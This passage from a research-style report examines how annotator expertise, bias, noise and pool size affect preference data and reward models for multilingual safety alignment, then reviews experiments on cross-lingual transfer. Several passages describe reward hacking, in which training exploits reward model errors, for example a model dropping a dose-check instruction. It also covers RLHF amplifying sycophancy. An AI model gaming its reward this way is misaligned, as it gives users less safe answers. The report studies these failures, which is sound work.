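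### Speakers, dialects and translations

De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024) assembled about 1,100 prompts in each of 28 languages for *RTP-LX*, to see whether speakers of a language agree on what is toxic in it. Most prompts began as English Reddit posts, which a professional translator adapted to the local culture, for instance by replacing George Washington with Toussaint Louverture for Haitian readers. For most languages, the team also collected 50 to 100 prompts that contained no profanity, were hard to translate into English and could lead to something offensive to a native speaker. For example, the answer to "What is the role of a monarch in a country?" may be sensitive in Thailand, where criticism of the royal family can have legal consequences.

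Three professional annotators per language rated the material for overall toxicity and for seven narrower harms, such as insults, bias and microaggressions (hurtful slights that aren't openly hostile). Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes larger gaps between ratings more, averaged 0.62 ± 0.2. This is substantial agreement for a subjective task. It is higher than the rough figure for HealthBench's physicians, but the scales, tasks and formulas differ too much to rank the two results.

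Part of the agreement may come from the instructions. De Wynter and colleagues gave all the annotators the same statement of values to consult in doubtful cases, which would make their labels more alike when they applied the policy. A list of toxic words could not have replaced the annotators, because it caught 24% of the toxic prompts on average and a smaller share of those written for a particular culture.

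RTP-LX shows that speakers of a language can judge prompts fairly consistently, but it doesn't show how much non-speakers would miss, because none rated the same prompts in translation. "Speaker" is also an imprecise qualification, since a language can have many dialects. The dialect labels on the Arabic prompts include Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi but none from the Maghreb, and de Wynter and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't cover dialects well enough.

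Social media companies face this problem daily. Their moderators judge posts through the same steps that annotators use to judge chatbot answers. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) interviewed moderators, platform staff and language activists about four languages and surveyed 562 frequent social media users for *Content Moderation in the Global South*, their study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit.

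Many of the mismatches involved language. A Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf, in a dialect she knew less well. Kenyans made most of the decisions on Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania, because outsourcing companies hired locally to avoid dealing with visas. A few Quechua moderators had to cover widely differing varieties of a mainly spoken language that people spell in different ways. Moderators in the Tamil study had to judge posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language.

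Other failures occurred even when a moderator understood the post, because no written rule allowed its removal. Former Quechua moderators, who worked from policies drafted in Spanish, recalled leaving harmful posts up because the Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. Tamil users reported that platforms ignored harassment based on caste, which the American policies did not list among the grounds for attacking a group. According to Elswah and colleagues, moderators had little power to change the policies, even if they were the company's best experts on the language.

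Rules that differ by country are also hard to keep track of. TikTok let Kenyan users post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed the same content from Tanzania. Moderators who had to apply several countries' rules told the researchers that they often forgot which rule belonged where. They also had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift with an hour's break. The median DICES rater took two minutes per conversation, but had more questions to answer.

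JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, gives moderators content in their own variety of Kiswahili and moderates it by each country's norms. Elswah and colleagues report that users were largely satisfied, but the platform has only about three million users, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a much larger platform.

Interviews like these show where judgments go wrong but do not give an error rate, and the companies publish too little for anyone to calculate one. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) reached similar conclusions from interviews with 22 AI experts who worked on the same languages. The experts say technology companies lack an economic reason to hire qualified moderators and so overlook cultural nuances of harm. Elswah worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

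Annotators need both local and technical knowledge to recognise some harms. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated English tests fail to capture harms rooted in a particular culture, such as false safety advice in Hausa about toxic local products. To catch such an error, an annotator has to recognise the product by its local name and know that it is poisonous. Cohere's Aya project labels such local harms, which depend on a place's language, products, laws, groups or history, separately from global harms in its red-teaming data.

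None of these studies compared all four combinations of language skill and subject knowledge, which the four judges of the paracetamol answer represent. A full test would have all four kinds of people label the same answers, then compare their labels with a verified answer key. Until someone runs one, the claim that judging harmful answers requires both kinds of expertise is too broad. A Hausa speaker can recognise a threat without a degree, and a doctor who doesn't know Hausa may be able to check a drug interaction if the translation is good. The case for requiring both is strongest when the danger lies in a technical fact that the wording or local setting changes, as with the spoons.

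### What annotators bring with them

Two speakers of the same language with the same training can still disagree about whether a post is harmful. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and measured their beliefs with questionnaires. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts prejudiced against Black people as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation between annotators. Those who thought hate speech did serious harm tended to rate the same posts as more racist, with a correlation of 0.53.

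A second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, was closer to ordinary labelling work. Six people rated each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. The associations with racist beliefs and views on hate speech were in the same direction as in the first study. All the posts were in English and all the annotators lived in the United States, so the results do not show which beliefs would divide annotators in Kano or Cusco.

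Annotators' race predicted their offensiveness ratings less well than one might expect. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate posts in African American English more harshly, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Black annotators do not necessarily speak the dialect, so this does not show that knowing it is useless. But these results do not support the assumption that a developer can recruit one member of a group to represent its views.

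Aroyo and colleagues found that which group agrees most within itself depends on the measure. In DICES, Latine raters had the highest agreement by a chance-corrected measure of reliability, while white raters had the highest by two other measures, one of which was the share of raters who chose the most popular response. A developer with three annotators in a language could not detect any of these patterns, because they could not tell a difference between groups from a difference between three individuals.

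### When experts disagree

A developer who sees HealthBench's figures might wonder why it should pay for experts at all. Doctors also disagree outside AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, but only 48% of the time for atypical cells, a borderline finding. In field trials of psychiatric diagnoses, the kappa for major depression was 0.28. If a harm question is about values, doctors also have no special right to answer it.

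The objection is sound for some disagreements but not all, because people can label the same answer differently for different reasons. If the lay speaker thinks two large spoons of syrup are safe and the doctor does not, they disagree about a fact. A dosing table settles it, even if nine lay speakers outvote the doctor. Two doctors can also disagree because one assumed a weaker syrup. Telling both the strength may end the dispute, which fits the higher rate of disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas found where information was missing.

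Whether a chat model should tell a parent what dose of a medicine to give, or only send the family to a clinic, is partly a question of values. A doctor can predict what an overdose does to a liver, and a local nurse may know that the clinic is a day's walk away. Both facts matter, but they don't determine how much risk a developer should accept for the sake of useful advice. Similarly, a Thai speaker can report that a comment on the monarchy will offend many readers, but that does not settle whether a model should refuse to make it. Elswah and colleagues warn that policies fitted to national norms can suppress posts about women's rights or LGBTQ issues. On such questions, a developer needs to know how opinions differ, which a single "correct" label from an expert would hide.

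Careless errors call for yet another response, because labels from an annotator who wasn't reading reveal nothing about facts or values. DICES excluded 15% of its American raters after quality checks for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Experts are also inconsistent with themselves. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis of atypical cells only 53% of the time. Such inconsistency isn't necessarily due to carelessness, but it isn't a difference in values either.

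In real data these reasons are hard to tell apart. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements would disappear if the same physicians graded the cases again. Even with 104 usable ratings per conversation, Aroyo and colleagues say they need further work to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Having few annotators makes this harder. When there are only two and they disagree, there is no majority, so a developer has to ask them for their reasons.

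The objection is right only that the expert's authority has limits. Neither a doctor nor a lay speaker of the language should decide the policy alone. The doctor's label should carry more weight on whether a dose is dangerous, and the speaker's should carry more weight on what the answer says when the doctor is relying on a translation.

### What agreement cannot show

Annotators with a shared blind spot can agree more than annotators who catch more harm. Suppose 100 Hausa answers include 10 that contain insults and 10 that recommend overdoses. Two lay speakers flag every insult and no overdose, so their kappa is 1, although they have missed half of the harmful answers. Two Hausa-speaking doctors flag all 20, and each also flags five borderline answers that the other does not. They agree on 90 answers, and their kappa is 0.73.

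A developer who picked annotators by their agreement would hire the lay speakers. Testing candidates against the developer's own labels, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, also fails if the developer's staff don't know the safe dose. A better test is to plant known errors among the answers and count how many each candidate finds. Someone who reads Hausa and knows the safe dose has to write those errors, or a Hausa speaker and a doctor have to write them together.

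## What statistics says about learning from a few annotators

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons of Hausa answers. It could ask 500 people for 20 each, or five people for 2,000 each. A preference pair doesn't record who made the choice, so the two datasets would look alike in training, but the model may learn much less from the one made by five people.

The difference depends on the errors in the labels. Annotators make random mistakes, such as when the nurse means to choose the answer with the correct dose but clicks on the wrong one. They also differ in their preferences, so one likes cautious answers that another finds patronising. A whole pool can also share a bias, for instance if everyone in it mistakes fluent Hausa for sound medical advice.

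| Source of error | More comparisons from the same annotators | More annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Reduce the uncertainty, but the preference still looks too weak | Same effect |
| Differences between annotators | Hardly help | Average the differences out |
| A bias the whole pool shares | Do not help | Help only if the newcomers don't share it |

### Random mistakes

Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers answer A, and let e be the share of labels that come out reversed by accident. A wins when the annotator prefers it and records this correctly, or when she prefers B and slips:

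observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the true preference rate p is 0.9 and the label error rate e is 0.2, the observed rate is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rate of 0.9 implies a reward gap of 2.2 and a rate of 0.74 implies a gap of about 1.05, so the reward model learns less than half of the true gap. Collecting more comparisons with the same error rate makes the estimate of 0.74 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.9.

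As long as e is below one half, random mistakes weaken the preference for A without reversing it, but they weaken the strongest preferences most. With e at 0.2, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, which limits the learned reward gap to 1.39. If careful annotators would reject a lethal dose 999 times in 1,000, the true gap is 6.9 and the learned gap is 1.38. The reward model would then penalise the lethal dose little more than an answer that careful annotators reject nine times in ten.

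A developer who knows e can undo the distortion, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives back 0.9. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into training. Their loss takes (1 − e) times the DPO loss for the recorded label, subtracts e times the loss for the opposite label, and divides the result by 1 − 2e. On average, this equals the loss on labels without mistakes. They also prove that the error of the trained model is at most proportional to

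1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. To reach the same bound as with clean labels, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at e = 0.2 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. The 10,000 Hausa comparisons, with one label in five reversed, would be worth about 3,600 clean ones. The bound applies to a simplified class of models. It also assumes that the starting model's answers vary enough to cover the features that matter, which may not hold for a model that writes poor Hausa.

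In a test on film reviews, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels, and the corrected version reached 0.99 despite the reversals. In practice e is unknown, and they suggest tuning it on held-out data. A wrong value leaves part of the distortion in place. In the example above, a developer who assumed 0.1 would recover 0.8 instead of 0.9.

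Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of e. If every pair had a clear winner and two annotators made mistakes independently, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators would then imply that e is about 0.16. But this calculation counts every disagreement as a mistake, and some must have been close calls or differences in taste.

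### Differences between annotators

Now suppose that nobody slips, and the developer wants to know how often Hausa speakers prefer the more cautious of two answers. Each annotator has a rate of her own, and these rates vary around the population's average p with a standard deviation of τ. If m annotators make n comparisons each, the variance of the estimated average is

τ²/m + (p(1 − p) − τ²)/(m × n)

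The second term shrinks with the total number of comparisons, whoever makes them. The first shrinks only with the number of people.

If p = 0.5 and τ = 0.10, most annotators choose the cautious answer between 40% and 60% of the time. With 500 people making 20 comparisons each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.007. With five people making 2,000 each, it is about 0.045, the same as for about 120 comparisons, each from a different person. The estimate from those five could easily be 42% or 58% when Hausa speakers as a whole choose caution 50% of the time. Even with a million comparisons from the same five people, the standard error would still be about 0.045.

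In this example, one annotator's comparisons are equivalent to at most 25 independent ones, however many she makes. If she made 67 comparisons, the median in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, they would be equivalent to 18 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any cluster of correlated judgments.

Annotators who work together can also form a cluster. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers annotators who share a vendor, a schedule and distressing material. If 1,000 of them work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments provide as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The 0.1 is illustrative because, as the paper notes, the correlation among RLHF annotators has not been measured directly.

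An uneven division of work has a similar effect. About 20 annotators produced 80% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. If they split that 80% equally and many others split the rest, differences between individuals would cause about as much error as in a pool of 31 people who each did the same amount of work.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much one annotator can affect a model ranking in a real panel. Three annotators rated emojis that several language models had chosen to go with sentences. Leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first, fourth or eighth depending on who was left out. The paper concludes that adding annotators could make the ranking reliable, but adding items could not. Because the annotators gave ratings, part of the variation between them came from how strictly they rated, which comparing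 two answers removes. But differences in strictness alone could not have reordered the models, because every annotator rated all of them.

Even with a large pool of annotators, a reward model can favour the answer with the lower average reward if the file doesn't record who made each choice. Suppose 70% of parents prefer the neighbourly answer B by a reward gap of 2, while the other 30%, who would follow the dose to the letter, prefer A by a gap of 6. A wins only 38% of the comparisons, so the reward model favours B, even though A has the higher average reward (0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4). A population in which everyone slightly preferred B would produce the same 38%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that when types of users differ, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators.

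### A bias the whole pool shares

If a single annotator keeps choosing neighbourly answers, we can't tell from her labels whether those answers are better or she just likes the tone. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that a version of this problem remains with any number of annotators. In their model, each answer has a true reward, and annotator k adds a personal bias θₖ to it whenever the answer has some attribute, such as a neighbourly tone. If the true reward of every neighbourly answer goes up by 1 and every annotator's bias goes down by 1, the predicted choices stay the same, so the labels fit both accounts equally well.

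The labels can still show that one annotator likes the tone more than another does, but only if both judged some of the same pairs in which only one answer has the tone, or if a chain of other annotators links them through such shared pairs.

Ferrara and colleagues tested how DPO handles a bias that annotators share. They added signatures to answers and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names. The smaller of their two main models signed with a woman's name half the time before training and 96% of the time afterwards. A version of DPO with a bias term for each annotator removed between 81% and 95% of such shifts. On MultiPref, a dataset with choices by 227 real annotators, ordinary DPO lengthened this model's average answer by 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the version with bias terms removed about half of that increase. Some of the longer answers were presumably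 better, so the right amount to remove is unknown.

The correction works only on an attribute that the developer has named and a program can detect. Length and first names are much easier to detect than an unsafe dose measured in kitchen spoons. The developer also has to decide how often the trained model should show the attribute, because the labels don't determine this. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased, though they did not test this. If the method works, a nurse's few hours would be best spent on pairs that the lay annotators have also judged.

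Even a slight shared bias can have a large effect after training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, this multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/β), or 3.3 when β is 0.1.

A shared bias may be a shared mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes annotators who share the user's misconception and so prefer the answer that repeats it. It conjectures that the problem is worse when annotators judge answers to their own prompts. Five annotators could judge answers to each other's prompts instead, but that wouldn't help if all five believed that two large spoons of syrup were safe.

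### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method for working out which annotators to trust when there is no answer key. It takes the majority label as a first guess at the truth and counts how often each annotator departs from it. It then gives the more accurate annotators more weight, revises the guess, and repeats until the results settle. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference data, estimating reliability and the hidden preferences together from several people's choices on the same pair.

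The method needs annotators to judge the same pairs because its only information is how often they agree. Suppose two annotators agree on 68% of pairs. Both could be right 80% of the time, or one could be right 95% of the time and the other 70%. A third annotator who judges the same pairs can show which is true. If she agrees with the first on 77% of pairs and with the second on 62%, and all three do better than chance, then the first, second and third annotators must be right 95%, 70% and 80% of the time, respectively.

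This calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. If two lay annotators share a mistaken belief about measuring medicine with spoons and the third annotator is a nurse, they will repeatedly outvote her on doses, and the method will rate her as unreliable.

Overlap also reduces the number of pairs a project can cover. If three people judge every pair, 10,000 judgments cover only about 3,300 pairs. MultiPref's organisers had four people judge each comparison, which is hard to copy in a language with five annotators. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites theoretical work in which, under certain assumptions, labelling new items is a better use of a large enough budget than labelling the same items again. A small project therefore has to give up some variety in its data to learn how good its annotators are. Large public pools can have too few votes per person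 to show much about any one of them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives the example of a dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, found a way to do without overlap. They generate the two answers with two different models, one better than the other, and look at how often each user picks the better model's answer:

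rate = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the rate at which attentive users pick the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.9 and a user picks the better model 70% of the time, η is 0.5. The developer has to know μ from another source, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference (μ = 0.6, η = 1) or barely attentive to a large one (μ = 1, η = 0.2).

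In their main experiments, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each, using a reward model to supply the attentive choices. On one dataset, training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rate over the starting model from 63% to 67%. They propose that engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to estimate μ, so a developer would still need someone who can judge Hausa answers. Dropping the least attentive fifth of a five-person pool would also mean dismissing one person after a few dozen choices. The method measures attention rather than taste or expertise, so a nurse who kept choosing the generally weaker model's answers would look careless even if those answers gave safer doses.

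### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model that has learned its annotators' habits can still score well in testing if the same people supplied the test data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this using BERT, a language model of that period, and three English datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. Adding the author's identity to each example raised accuracy on all three datasets. Accuracy on science questions rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, but the gain on commonsense questions could have been chance. BERT could also recognise the most productive authors from their writing.

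Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by authors whose work it had not seen. On the science questions, which had 84 authors, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. To check whether those authors had written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive authors one at a time and moved some of each author's examples into training. Accuracy on that author's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so unfamiliar habits were a large part of the difficulty. The effect was weak in the third dataset, which had 380 authors and over 400,000 examples.

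These workers wrote text, which carries more of a person's style than a choice between two answers. InstructGPT's reward models were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate on annotators they had not trained on. The risk of learning individual annotators' habits is greater in small projects, where the same few people write the prompts, correct the answers and choose between them. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the test set and the training set. With five annotators, that means keeping at least one out of the training set, and if only one is kept out, the model is judged by that person's habits.

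### From a poor reward model to bad behaviour

Even a reward model that is right about most answers can make a language model's answers worse, because training can exploit the reward model's errors, a problem called reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. Smaller reward models learned from the gold model's choices. Training against these smaller models at first improved the answers, as scored by the gold model, then made them worse.

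Suppose a Hausa reward model has learned from lay annotators to favour a friendly tone but has learned nothing about doses. Early in training, the chat model's answers get friendlier, and speakers would probably welcome the change. With further training, the chat model may drop the instruction to check the strength on the medicine bottle because it sounds stiff, and the reward model doesn't penalise the omission. The Icelandic reward model that gave high scores to empty lines was easier to catch because anyone could see the fault.

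DPO also has this problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and decline in DPO-type training, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

More data allow more training before the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this rule held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the improvement by only about 40%. In their experiments, curves of this shape with an added constant fitted the results well, even after random noise changed a third of the labels. They conclude that a developer with fewer comparisons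 should let the model drift less from its starting point.

Aouad and colleagues assume independent labels, and one gold model made all the choices in their experiments, so their setup has no differences between annotators. Their result suggests that small languages would lose little by using a modest dataset, but with five real annotators, the improvement would be measured by the taste of those five.

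### What the formulas assume

The variance formula treats annotators as a random sample of speakers. Actual annotators are the people a vendor could reach, often graduates who know English, so their average can be biased in ways the formula doesn't account for. The standard deviation of 0.10 is only an illustration. With five people, the standard error would be 0.023 if the standard deviation were 0.05, and 0.09 if it were 0.20.

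The right value of τ depends on the question. Competent annotators hardly differ on whether 720 mg of paracetamol is too much for a 12 kg child, so τ is close to zero and five of them are nearly as good as 500. But they may differ widely on whether the answer should give a dose at all. A small pool is therefore less of a problem for facts its members know than for tone, caution and values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes pick an answer without having had a preference beforehand, in which case the formulas have no true rate to estimate.

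The calculations also treat the Hausa comparisons as the only source of information, but a chat model has already been trained on English text about paracetamol and may have learned from English preference data that overdoses are bad. A few hundred Hausa comparisons could be enough for some purposes if that knowledge carries over, but even 10,000 could be too few if it doesn't, or if English-speaking annotators' habits carry over with it. Only training experiments can measure how much transfers.

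## Training experiments with preferences borrowed from other languages

Suppose the developer of the Hausa chat model has thousands of English preference pairs, some of them about medicines, and none in Hausa. The cheapest plan is to train on the English pairs and hope that the Hausa answers improve too. This plan relies on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. Transfer is plausible because a multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages. A training step that makes the model less likely to recommend an overdose in English may also make it less likely to do so in Hausa.

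The developer could instead run the pairs through a translation system and train on the Hausa versions, keeping the English labels. The labels would then apply to Hausa answers that no annotator had compared. Suppose the English annotator rejected an answer that recommended one and a half tablespoons of the syrup, three times the limit for the 12 kg child. If the system mistranslates "tablespoons" as "teaspoons", the rejected Hausa answer gives an acceptable dose, and training makes the model less likely to produce it.

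A reward model trained on English pairs can also score Hausa answers directly. A chat model trained with DPO on English pairs can do the same, because the DPO derivation expresses the reward through the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and its starting model assign to an answer. Either model can then label new pairs of Hausa answers that the chat model writes. These plans don't require a Hausa-speaking annotator, but they all depend on a model that already has some competence in Hausa.

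### Twenty-three languages and no annotators

Dang and colleagues tested transfer in more languages than the other experiments described here did. They trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for 23 languages. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each prompt. Command, a Cohere model that is best at English, answered in English, and a translation system converted its answer into the target language. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for many languages, answered directly in that language. A Cohere reward model, rather than annotators, then picked the better answer.

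The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time. This suited Dang and colleagues, who wanted their model to avoid translationese, the unnatural wording that translation leaves behind. But it also means that anyone who knew which model wrote each answer could guess most of the labels without reading the answers. Such pairs can teach a model to write naturally, but they are less likely to teach it which of two naturally worded answers is dangerous.

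To measure transfer, the team kept the budget at 50,000 prompts and compared English-only training with an equal split among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. They then compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 in the languages absent from preference training. With online reinforcement learning, the trained model won 46.3% of comparisons after English-only training and 54.9% after training in five languages. The English-only result was still an improvement over the original, because the trained model lost only 39.3% of comparisons and the rest were ties.

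The 46.3% is an average over 22 languages and the 54.9% over 18, but this hardly affects the conclusion, because the win rate across all 23 languages rose by a similar amount, from 46.4% to 54.4%. These averages imply a win rate of about 53% in the five training languages, so the languages without preference pairs did at least as well as those with them.

Transfer was much weaker with DPO. In the languages absent from preference training, the win rate was 42.9% after English-only training and 43.3% after training in five languages. DPO worked better when every language had its own pairs. Over all 23 languages, the win rate rose from 43.3% with English alone to 47.0% when the 50,000 prompts covered every language, and to 50.2% with 230,000 prompts. A small lab that chooses DPO because it is cheaper may therefore gain less from borrowed preferences. In online training with 230,000 prompts,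 the model deteriorated after half a pass through the data, and Dang and colleagues suspect that it was exploiting the reward model's errors in some languages.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with Cohere's reward model on 87.3% of a sample of rankings, so the test partly measures how well Aya 23 learned to produce answers that a similar AI judge rates highly. Aya 23 had already been trained on text and example answers in all 23 languages, so the results don't cover languages in which a model has had little training.

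### An English reward model reads Korean

A reward model only has to evaluate text in a language, which is easier than generating it. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model trained in English could replace a separate model for each language. They gathered 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two reward models on each version, based on different 3-billion-parameter language models. They then tested the reward models on a translated version of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known.

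The English reward model was more accurate on average in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. On the safety pairs, it led by 0.2 to 4.5 points. Much of its average lead came from reasoning tasks such as mathematics and programming, where it was up to 26.7 points more accurate on the Chinese test. Without that category, the English model would still lead by 1 to 5 points in Spanish, Italian and Korean, but would trail by 2 to 3 points in Chinese. On ordinary Chinese chat, it trailed by 11 to 14 points.

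Hong and colleagues think English training does the least damage to what the underlying model has already learned. They gave the reward models the same passage in five languages and examined the hidden states, the numbers a model uses internally to represent a text. The hidden states for the five languages were most alike after training in Korean, and stayed closest to those of the original model after training in English. A simpler explanation is that the English pairs were originals while the others contained translation errors, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

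The advantage carried over to chat models. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese-made model, wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Qwen was then trained on these pairs with DPO. Labels from the English reward model worked as well as those from the target-language reward model in Chinese, and better in the other three languages. The largest gain from the English model's labels was in Spanish, where they raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.3 points, according to an AI judge.

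Even good English reward models lose a lot of accuracy in other languages. ArmoRM, a publicly available model that Hong and colleagues tested, scored 90.4% in English but only 71.5% in Korean and 69.6% in Chinese, where guessing would score about 50%. Both languages have far more text available for training than Hausa does.

### Labels from an English-aligned model

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, needed no separate reward model. They started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had gone through DPO on UltraFeedback, the English dataset with AI-made labels. For each of 3,000 prompts in several languages, the model wrote ten answers. Each answer y then received the score

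score = β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) − α × length of y

where π is the model after English DPO and π₀ is the model before it. The second term, whose size α sets, is a penalty that keeps long answers from winning by length alone. The prompt x is in English even when the answer is not, with an added instruction to reply only in, say, Swahili. All ten answers share the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) in the DPO derivation doesn't affect their order.

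In the Hausa example, suppose English DPO made the careful answer 20 times as probable as before and the overdose answer twice as probable. With β at 0.1, their scores before the length penalty are 0.30 and 0.07. The highest-scoring of the ten answers becomes the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The model trains on these new pairs with DPO, then writes new answers for another round.

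Yang and colleagues compared the labels for 100 pairs per language with the choices of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. In Spanish, Russian, German and French, the labels matched 61% to 69% of the time with the English prompt, but only 54% to 57% with a prompt in the answer's own language. When the answers were translated into English before scoring, the match rate was 46% to 48%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

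Even with the English prompt, about 35% of the labels in those four languages disagreed with GPT-4o. If these were all random mistakes, a developer would need about 11 times as many comparisons as with clean labels, according to the bound by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. That is feasible, since producing the labels takes only computing time. But more labels won't correct a bias such as favoring a certain tone.

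Yang and colleagues also ran the method in three languages with fewer resources. The win rates were low because GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model.

| Language | Win rate before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.35% | 10.23% | 14.09% |
| Swahili | 3.43% | 4.98% | 6.28% |
| Thai | 14.17% | 27.83% | 29.55% |

Longer answers may explain part of the improvement. In the main experiment, with English and the four other European languages, answers became a third longer, and the average win rate rose by 12.72 points but by only 5.97 after correcting for length. The figures for Bengali, Swahili and Thai are not corrected for length. Swahili gained the least, and after two rounds GPT-4 still preferred the stronger model's answer about 94% of the time.

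### Translated pairs in Hindi and Basque

Translation can damage a preference pair, for instance by translating the commands in computer code so that the chosen answer no longer works. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) had a large Llama model translate English training data into Hindi, with instructions to leave code, web addresses and formulas unchanged. They compared this with Google's translation service, and used another language model to discard every translation that fell short of full marks, which removed about half the data.

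Their most striking comparison, which used example answers for the model to imitate rather than preference pairs, found that the benefit of filtering depended on the translator. With Llama's translations, a model trained on 40,000 filtered Hindi examples beat one trained on 200,000 unfiltered examples in three of four tests. With Google's translations, the model trained on the larger unfiltered set won three of the four.

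For the preference stage, Paul and colleagues compared training on 100,000 filtered pairs with training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Each model had first been trained on example answers from the same filtered or unfiltered source. The results were roughly equal, so filtering saved computing time without clearly improving the model. With filtered Llama translations, DPO raised the share of Hindi instructions that the model followed from about 46% to 56%. But the preference data mixed Hindi pairs with English ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the translated half.

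Language models often refuse to translate unsafe examples, so these, about 5% of the data, had to go through Google's service instead of the careful method. Mistranslations could do the most harm in these examples. Paul and colleagues didn't test whether the finished model was safe.

In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) translated an entire preference dataset, 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, into Basque. They used the pairs for DPO on two versions of Llama 3.1. One was Meta's chat model, and the other had been trained further on about 520 million words of Basque text and then on translated example answers. A native Basque speaker marked each answer to 100 prompts as correct, partially correct or wrong. The team had translated these prompts by hand from an English test.

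After training on the translated pairs, the Basque-trained model's correct answers rose from 23 to 30, while those of Meta's chat model fell from 6 to 2. With only 100 prompts and one reader, either change could be due to chance, but the gap between the two models is too large for that. In English, Meta's model answered 91 of the same prompts correctly, still far more than the Basque-trained model's 30.

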